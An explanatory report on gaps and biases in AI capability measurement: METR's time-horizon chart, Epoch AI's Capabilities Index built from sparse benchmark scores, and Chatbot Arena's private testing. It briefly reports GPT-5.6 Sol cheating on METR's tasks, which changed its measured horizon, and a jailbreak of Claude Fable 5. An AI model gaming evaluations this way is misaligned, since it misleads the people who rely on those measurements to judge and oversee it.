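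The claim about METR's choices is also overstated, at least for the old suite. During 2025 METR added two DeepSeek models, some of Alibaba's Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, all open models that were unlikely to set a record. By METR's own count, 16 of the 33 models with TH1 scores were not state of the art. The criticism fits the January set better, because only three of those 14 models were not state of the art.

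Gulyas refitted 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, which show how keeping only record-holders changes the trend. On the isotonic curve, 12 of the 18 beat every earlier model in the set. The doubling time is 130 days for all 18 models and 142 days for the 12 record-holders. The trend line fits the record-holders slightly better, explaining 88% of the variation in (logarithmic) horizons instead of 85%. Keeping only record-holders therefore makes growth look a little steadier, as the critics would expect, but also slower. It looks slower because the excluded models from 2023 and early 2024 were far below the record and the later ones only just missed it, so including them makes the trend steeper.

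All 18 models came from leading developers, and METR had chosen each one for testing. So the comparison can't show how fast weaker developers were improving, or what the trend would look like if it included the models METR never tested.

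## Epoch AI's index built from an incomplete table of scores

METR runs much the same set of tasks on every model it measures, so each new point on its chart needs a full round of testing. Epoch AI avoids most of that work with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines existing scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. In late 2026 the index covered 264 models, compared with METR's few dozen. But the table of scores behind it is mostly blank, so some models have no ECI and others have one that depends on a handful of benchmarks.

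### Which models Epoch AI tests

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and chooses which models to test on them. Its top priority is to track the best performance available, so it tests leading releases from the main AI companies first. It is also interested in the best models with downloadable weights, models from outside the United States, and models whose training compute it can estimate. Those groups let it study how performance varies with openness, country and compute.

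This order leaves weaker models with less coverage. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) promised to cover old and new models, small and large, and said that many results would be published on the day of release. But in a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff said that coverage of smaller models was "spottier". If a small open model has no score, Epoch AI may not have got round to testing it, but this is a less likely explanation for a flagship model from a leading company.

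Epoch AI also reports its own results only for models it can run, so it has none for PaLM and Gopher, which Google and DeepMind kept for internal use. Both were among the largest language models of their day, and their absence is not evidence of their quality.

### Scores from other organisations

The current index uses 59 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the organisation runs 13 itself, takes 32 from other organisations' leaderboards and 14 from developers' own reports. Others therefore decided which models to test on the other 46. The developer-reported benchmarks are mostly older and easier, and Epoch AI added them to cover a wider range of difficulty. Developers may publish only flattering scores, but Epoch AI argues that its own runs and the independent leaderboards limit this bias because they report results regardless of the outcome.

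METR's time horizon is one of the 32 outside benchmarks, so the ECI is not a fully independent check on METR's figure for a model that METR has measured. If METR has not measured a model, the ECI has one fewer score for it.

Combining sources also means combining different test conditions. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, with an error of about 3 points. It attributes the difference to settings such as the wording of the prompt. If two models' scores come from different sources, such settings could also explain a ten-point gap between them.

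### How the index handles a missing score

The ECI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

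This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the available scores. It ignores blank cells rather than counting them as zeros.

Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0, benchmark B has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1. A model that scores 73% on A has a capability of about 1, because the curve gives 73% when capability is one unit above difficulty. The model has never taken B, but the formula predicts a score of 27% because the model's capability is one unit below B's difficulty.

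That prediction is possible only because other models have taken both benchmarks. Suppose a second model scores 88% on A and 50% on B, and a third scores 95% on A and 73% on B. Their scores on A imply capabilities of 2 and 3. The second model's 50% on B then implies that B's difficulty is 2, and the third model's 73% implies that its slope is 1.

If only the second model had taken both benchmarks, B's difficulty would still be 2, but any slope would fit. The first model's predicted score on B would be 38% with a slope of 0.5 and 12% with a slope of 2. If no model had taken both, even B's difficulty would be unknown. Adding ten units to B's difficulty and to the capability of every model that took B would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so there would be no way to tell from the scores whether the models that took B were better or worse than those that took A. However, A and B don't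 need to share models if each shares enough with a third benchmark.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, fitted the formula by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. Epoch AI announced a move to a Bayesian version on 4 November 2026, according to its page on Alexander Barry, who leads the index. The new version produces a range of plausible values for each capability, and the published ECI is the average of that range. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

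A missing score can also affect other models' ECI scores, because Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. Any model tested on several benchmarks helps to set their difficulties, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models. METR, by contrast, fits each model's success curve separately, so leaving one model out does not change another's time horizon.

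This matters most for new benchmarks. If every model tested so far has scored close to zero, the scores fit a hard benchmark and an extremely hard one almost equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason.

### How full the table is

The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about 19% of the cells were filled. On average, each model had scores on between seven and eight benchmarks.

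With 264 models and 59 benchmarks, the table now has 15,576 cells. Every model needs at least four scores, so at least about 7% of the cells are full. For the table to be as full as it was in 2025, the average model would need 11 or 12 scores.

Some missing scores matter more than others. An early model would score about 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a recent one would score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Epoch AI could already guess both results, so running those tests would add little. Scores in the middle of the curve are more useful because a small difference in capability changes them.

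Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a model in the index only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90% after two adjustments. The first sets the score for random guessing to zero. The second allows for faulty questions, such as those in the first version of FrontierMath, which had an error rate of 43% across its three easier tiers.

Under this rule, a model's scores help determine whether it appears in the index. A strong model with eight scores, five of them above 90%, would have only three in the required range, so it would get no ECI until someone tested it on a harder benchmark. A weak model with five scores below 10% would likewise be left out. Epoch AI can reduce the first problem by adding difficult benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported nine additions to its benchmark collection in June and another 13 by early July, seven of which also feed into the index.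 According to Epoch AI, the most likely reason a model has no ECI is that the organization is still trying to obtain more scores for it.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview appears on METR's chart, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* lists it among the models with a cybersecurity index score and no general ECI.

### ECI scores for the models METR left out

The index covers all three models that METR listed as missing in August 2026. It also covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested but left off its chart. The figures below are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, before the change of method, with 90% ranges in brackets.

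| Model without a point on METR's chart | ECI | Previous model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | 149.2 (147.8–150.6) | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 (149.3–154.1) |

The record ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so each of the two OpenAI models improved on its predecessor by roughly two months' worth of progress. The difference for Opus 4.7 is too small to be clear evidence of improvement, but it does not suggest a decline.

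Despite its number, xAI released Grok 4.3 two months after Grok 4.20, and its beta version scored about three points lower. Unlike the gap on METR's chart, this is some evidence of a regression. It isn't conclusive, because the ranges overlap slightly, the two models may have been tested on different benchmarks, and the finished Grok 4.3 may differ from the beta. By July xAI had released Grok 4.5, which scored 153.9, above both.

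The index also adds information about two models that did have METR scores. GPT-5.3-Codex has a time horizon 1% shorter than GPT-5.2's but an ECI almost three points higher. Epoch AI scored three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (March 2025), 143.0 (May) and 145.8 (June). The June version, which METR tested, was therefore probably no worse than the earlier two.

A 90% range also roughly shows how much a model's score depends on a few results. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has an ECI of 143.8, with a range from 140.5 to 157.8. That range extends from slightly below o3-mini (January 2025) to level with Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). Qwen3-Max's few most informative scores are probably inconsistent with each other. Its ECI is too uncertain to be used to judge whether the next Qwen model is better or worse.

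### What the robustness tests removed

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether its results depended on which scores it happened to have. Its main finding was that the capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. (The paper's units are much larger than ECI points. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.56.)

In one test, the researchers dropped a random selection of the benchmarks, refitted the formula and recalculated the yearly rise, repeating this 100 times. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of results were between 0.43 and 0.64. No single benchmark seems responsible for the trend. However, the paper does not state what fraction of the benchmarks they dropped, and dropping two of the 38 would be a much easier test than dropping 20.

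The main analysis included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Changing that minimum had little effect on most models' estimated capabilities, but lowering it produced more outliers, with surprisingly high or low estimates. This supports Epoch AI's decision to leave out models with very few scores.

A third check comes closest to testing the predictions for blank cells. In tenfold cross-validation, researchers hide a tenth of the data, predict it from the rest, and repeat this until they have hidden every part once. The paper reports a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two similar models on a benchmark when only one of them has been tested on it.

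All three checks start from scores that someone chose to produce and publish. If the missing scores tend to be lower than the rest, removing more scores at random will not reveal that. Suppose a model scores 83%, 73% and 63% on three benchmarks that all have difficulty 0 and slope 1. The average is 73%, so the model's capability is about 1.0. Removing one score at random gives a capability of 1.27, 1.0 or 0.75, and the median is still 1.0. But if someone always withholds the lowest score, the result is always 1.27, which overstates capability by about half a year of progress. An analyst who saw only the two higher scores could not find this error by dropping one of them at random.

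The random test also removed benchmarks rather than models, and any model that was never in the original table was missing from all 100 versions. The narrow spread of results therefore doesn't rule out that the trend would look different if the untested models were included.

The paper also made one non-random comparison, between recent benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score and those on which none had. Developers have more reason to optimise for the first group, and could also choose which of those results to publish. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on that group, equal to between two and three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

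The choice of which years to include also affected the result. The main analysis left out models from before 2023 because so few had enough scores. When the researchers put back about 100 scores from those years, the yearly rise fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units, just below the 95% range from the random-removal test. Some of the difference may be real, since progress may have been slower before 2023, but the researchers also consider the early estimates much less reliable. The random-removal test could not have predicted the drop because it never changed the period under study.

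The researchers also left random gaps in the simulations they used to test whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. They invented models and benchmarks and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. The paper's estimate of 1.95 times faster growth is therefore weaker support for METR's steeper trend since 2024. Real gaps are less evenly spread than the simulated ones, so the true rate of false alarms could be higher.

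### Specialised models

The formula gives each model a single number for capability. Every benchmark's slope is positive, so a model with a higher capability should beat a model with a lower one on every benchmark. This is a reasonable approximation for general-purpose models of very different strength. It fails when one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, because the formula predicts that the same model will be better at both.

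The largest errors in the paper follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar imbalance across most generations of Claude, although the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ECI.

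A specialised model's ECI depends on which benchmark scores are in the table. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a general ECI of 164, with 167 for software engineering. Astra led on the full set of benchmarks, but Fable would have led by three points if the table had held only software results. The six points between Astra's mathematics and software scores equal about five months of progress at the recent pace.

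The same problem can make a model appear to get worse over time. If a new Claude model first gets scores from coding leaderboards and its mathematics results arrive a month later, its ECI may fall even though the model has not changed.

Specialisation also helps explain why the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher ECI than Claude Opus 4 (145.8 against 143.0), even though its time horizon is about half as long. The ECI covers mathematics, science and visual reasoning as well as software.

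Specialized models can look especially weak on the ECI. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, scores 95.6, while Meta's Llama 2-13B, an older general model less than half its size, scores 105.6. Few programmers would prefer Llama for that reason. More recently, Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored half a point below the earlier Kimi K2.6. That difference is far too small to establish a decline, and a general index is poorly suited to measuring progress in a coding model.

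Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity help with such cases, but a model gets a score on one only if it has results between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks. Some models with a general ECI do not qualify.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside extension posted on LessWrong, gives each model four capabilities instead of one. It started from the observation that most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Four capabilities can represent both patterns, but estimating them takes more data than estimating one, and the average model in the 2025 table had fewer than eight scores.

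## Models too capable for METR's tasks and the estimates that filled the gap

When models become too capable for the benchmarks in its index, Epoch AI can add a harder one that somebody else has already built. But METR has to write new tasks itself, and ideally find people to time on them, which takes much longer. In 2026 the best models reached the limit of METR's hardest tasks. A model could then lack a time horizon because it was too capable for METR to measure, and other people began to estimate the missing figures.

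### How models reached the longest tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind its original time horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less. The larger suite from January has more long tasks, but none over 30 hours.

METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models sooner than people at METR expected. On 14 January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon at about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a record of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). Three weeks after that forecast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's corrected estimate for it was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

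The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. That left five tasks on which a better model could succeed where Opus 4.6 never had.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR logged eight additions between 3 February and 8 May, and no more up to 2 September.

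The ceiling may explain why some models are missing, but probably not all of them. The beta version of Grok 4.3 has a slightly lower ECI than GPT-5, whose time horizon is under four hours. Unless Grok 4.3 is much better at software than at everything else, METR's tasks were hard enough to measure it.

### Why the upper end of the range is so loose

METR's curve has two unknowns for each model, the horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$. To estimate both reliably, METR needs some tasks that the model nearly always completes and others that it mostly fails. A very strong model fails few tasks of any length, so METR has to extrapolate to estimate where the curve crosses 50%.

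METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a slope of about 0.6, compared with about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.6's curve still predicts a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite, so METR has data for the upper part of the S-shaped curve but hardly any for the lower part.

A made-up model shows what this does to the estimate. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, and the only other evidence is its success rate $q$ on a group of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points has

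$$\beta = \frac{\ln 9 - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}}{\ln 16}, \qquad \ln h = \ln 16 + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

with $h$ in hours.

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 30 hours |
| 70% | 91 hours |
| 80% | about 1,800 hours |

If there are 20 tasks in the group, each row differs from the next by two tasks. Going from eight successes to 10 adds six hours, while going from 14 to 16 adds more than 1,700 hours. METR estimates its error ranges by redrawing the tasks at random, and some draws leave out most of the failures. That is why the range for Opus 4.6 runs from a little under half the estimate to 5.5 times the estimate. The same effect helps explain why METR's upper limit for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11,400 hours after it excluded the model's cheating.

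When METR leaves out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon drops, almost entirely because of four tasks in machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is still longer than the 5 hours 20 minutes that METR estimated for Opus 4.5 in January.

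### The March 2026 correction and other ways to fit the curve

The mistake that METR corrected on 3 March was a penalty on steep curves. Instead of maximising the likelihood alone, its software maximised

$$10 \times (\text{weighted log-likelihood}) - \beta^2$$

where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term rewards a small $\beta$, which is why the curves came out too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, which is how Opus 4.6 came to have 14.5 hours at first. METR has since raised the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

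METR's researchers then looked for other choices that could matter as much, and found several. Under the logistic curve, for example, a strong model should almost never fail very easy tasks. Real models occasionally do, and the fitting procedure accommodates those failures by flattening the whole curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

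METR also tried about a dozen alternative curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some with no fixed shape. The horizon estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. METR tested the alternatives by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The most accurate was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which implies a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. This is some reason to think the published 12 hours is too high.

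Errors in the human times also tend to inflate the horizon. METR found that 80% of its expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and most of its longest tasks have only an estimate. When estimates are noisy, the highest ones are more likely to be too high than too low. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks. METR warns against relying on these numbers because it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

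At least one adjustment raises the estimates. METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who succeeded, which makes the task look easier than it is if many others gave up. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Most of these alternatives stay within METR's original range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, so better statistical methods could improve the estimate somewhat but could not make up for the lack of long tasks.

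### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's update of 20 November that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to a Newsroom America article drawn from *MIT Technology Review*. The article says task lengths on the original chart doubled every four months. That is close to the 131 days METR calculated in January for models since 2023, but the original paper's figure for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

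The update's longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but if METR has to estimate how long those tasks take people, the human times will still be noisy. Adding longer tasks also works only up to a point. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project usually splits into parts. Many very long tasks may be collections of shorter ones. If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks of work might make progress on projects of any size, and its time horizon would no longer mean much. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need.

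The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on these. For example, they were not as good as people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Training them on tasks like choosing a research direction is harder because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

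METR can extend its trend without filling every earlier gap, by running the new tasks on the latest models and leaving the spring models without a score. If it later tests Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, readers will have to look for the new scores among the older points on the chart.

METR is also trying a way of comparing models that does not depend on long tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR gave people eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is direct evidence that the newer model is more useful for that task, and the measure has no 16-hour ceiling. But each comparison takes many hours of people's time, so this method is unlikely to cover more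 models than the chart does.

### Converting ECI scores into time horizons

While METR's chart went without updates, Epoch AI kept publishing ECI scores for new models, and some people used those scores to predict the missing time horizons. They estimated the relationship between ECI and time horizon from models that had both, then applied it to models that had only an ECI score.

Both methods use the same S-shaped curve, so it is easy to see what the conversion assumes. Suppose that the difficulty of a task on the ECI scale rises steadily with the logarithm of its length $t$, so that difficulty is $a + b\ln t$. A model has an even chance on tasks whose difficulty equals its capability $C$, and METR calls the length of those tasks $h$. Therefore

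$$\ln h = \frac{C - a}{b}$$

and every extra ECI point multiplies the time horizon by the same amount.

The assumption is doubtful for short tasks because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Models crossing it gained a lot of time horizon with little extra capability. A conversion based partly on those models will give later models too many hours per ECI point.

More generally, *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, so equal steps on such scales may not be equal gains. A higher score is still evidence that a model is better, but the size of the difference is much less informative.

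A rough conversion from ECI to time horizon shows how large the errors can be. The record ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's January estimate of the time horizon's doubling time, for models since 2024, was 89 days, or 4.1 doublings a year. One doubling therefore corresponds to about 3.4 ECI points. The table starts from GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150 and a time horizon of 214 minutes.

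| Model | ECI | Converted 50% horizon | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 52 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 145.8 | 91 minutes | 39 minutes (older tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 9.8 hours | 12 hours |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | 149.2 | 3.0 hours | none |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 11.8 hours | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 21 hours | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 34 hours | 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating |

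The conversion is close for Opus 4.6, but it gives half the measured time horizon for Opus 4 and more than double for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it ranks those two models in the wrong order. GPT-5.3-Codex's ECI lead over GPT-5.2 converts to a horizon roughly 80% longer, but METR measured one 1% shorter. A converted figure is therefore poor evidence about whether a model's time horizon fell slightly from one version to the next.

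Errors in the estimates grow outside the range METR has measured. Using the 131-day doubling time since 2023 instead of the 89-day one lowers the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 34 hours to about 16, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 21 hours to about 12, which is below METR's ceiling. The uncertainty in GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI alone gives a range of 21 to 66 hours.

METR's later work has barely tested these predictions above 16 hours. Its three results for GPT-5.6 Sol are too far apart to usefully support or contradict the 34-hour prediction. Mythos Preview has no general ECI score to convert.

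### Whether the hours describe real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such estimates far exceed the length of tasks AI can complete inside AI companies. Naam compared them with data OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. At 80% success, estimates matched to the companies' models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. An estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

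Part of the gap may come from a bad estimate. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes in February. On METR's trend since 2024, the record would have reached just under six hours by 1 September. To reach 26.7 hours by then, it would have had to double every 46 days, about twice as fast as the trend. Progress may have accelerated that much, but a conversion that is too steep would produce the same number.

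But six hours is still nearly 30 times OpenAI's figure. Even the 70 minutes, which involves no conversion, is about six times that figure. So a better estimate of the missing scores would still leave much of the disagreement.

Naam considers the objection that the ECI may be the wrong measure, which would affect the converted figures but not the 70 minutes. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The argument uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures. In September, however, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by only three points on Epoch AI's software index, which is less than a factor of two at 3.4 points per doubling.

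The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, could matter much more. Suppose 15% of a company's internal tasks are impossible for any model, whatever their length, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential. To succeed on 80% of all the tasks, a model would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. For a model with a slope like Opus 4.6's, this would make the 80% horizon ten times shorter. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon. METR tries to avoid this problem by making its tasks self-contained and well specified.

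A 12-minute horizon at OpenAI and a much longer one on METR's tasks could both be correct. In its account of its chart, METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and says the human times are those of someone new to a project, who needs longer than an experienced colleague. It also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

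Naam's evidence on growth is harder to answer this way. If internal work were harder by a fixed factor, its horizon would be shorter but would double just as quickly. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with different absolute horizons. But according to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference lasts, the chart's doubling time will be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at research.

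Results on METR's longer tasks could show whether 26.7 hours was a good estimate of a score that nobody had measured, but only tests on the work itself can show how well that score predicts success in a particular workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on its index.

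## Chatbot Arena and results that developers choose to show

METR chooses which results go on its chart, but on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, developers can test several versions of a model privately and then choose which one to release. Arena adds models quickly once they are public. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it listed Claude Opus 4.6 on 6 February 2026, two weeks before METR did. By 1 May it had also listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, the three models that METR's chart still lacked in August. Private testing therefore leaves few visible gaps. It mainly affects the published scores, which can be too high because the lower ones stayed private.

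### How votes become ratings

A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena turns the results of these "battles" into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating competitors from paired contests. Each model $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and the chance that voters prefer it to model $j$ is

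$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best match all the votes, and Arena rescales them into points like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 15-point lead means voters prefer the stronger model about 52% of the time, and a 100-point lead means 64%.

The method can compare two models that were never matched against each other. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the ratings imply that A would usually beat C. But the ratings measure how much voters like a model's answers, so they also depend on who votes and what they ask.

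### How models join and leave the site

An October 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* limits the leaderboard to models that are available to the public worldwide or whose developers have publicly promised a release within two weeks. A model also needs at least 1,000 votes. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the score whatever it is, so a developer can't hide a bad result for a model that is already on sale.

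Different rules apply to unreleased models. Arena gives each model an anonymous label, collects votes, sends the results privately to the developer and takes the model off the site. The developer can withdraw it early and test several variants. If the developer never releases a variant, its score stays private. If the developer does release it, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

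Public models usually have equal chances of appearing in a battle, though Arena makes adjustments. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, listed extra battles for new and leading models as an example, but the October version drops that example. Arena says it reweights votes so that unequal sampling does not bias the ratings.

Arena can retire a model from battles if the public can no longer use it, if a newer model exists in the same series, or if several developers offer cheaper and better models. It also removes a model from the leaderboard if its API becomes unavailable within 30 days of launch, however good the model is.

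Claude Fable 5, a strong model, ran into this kind of trouble. The US government restricted access to it on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak, a way round its safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July. On 12 July, Arena recalculated the model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Any score change that day came from using a different set of votes, so it is weak evidence that the model's ability changed.

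### Private tests, sampling and removals up to April 2025

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known criticism of the site, but it describes the site as it was at an earlier stage. The paper drew on about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Arena had left private tests out of the data it released. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, asking each anonymous model to identify itself. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and the researchers could not trace 14 to any developer.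 They also collected the data just before Meta released Llama 4, when Meta may have been testing more variants than usual.

The researchers showed that developers could publish the best of many results. They could count the variants but not see their scores, so they could not show how much any developer gained this way. Private testing was common. *Celebrating Community Impact*, which the operators published under their earlier name, LMArena, counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

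A more basic problem with Llama 4 was that the model on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has since said that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). Comparing a later Llama with that first score would mean comparing it with a version most people never used.

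Chatbot Arena sampled models very unevenly. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a model with ten times as many votes has about a third of the error. A 20-point drop between two rarely sampled models is therefore much weaker evidence of decline than the same drop between two heavily sampled ones.

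Developers also receive prompts from their models' battles and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, and the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. If a developer trained one model this way but not the next, the new model's Arena rating could fall even if it was more capable in general.

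The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of those with downloadable weights and 80% of proprietary ones, so the gap between open and proprietary models is fairly small.

### The bias from publishing the best of several

A developer has ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,200. Each variant's measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer releases the variant with the highest score, and that score goes on the leaderboard.

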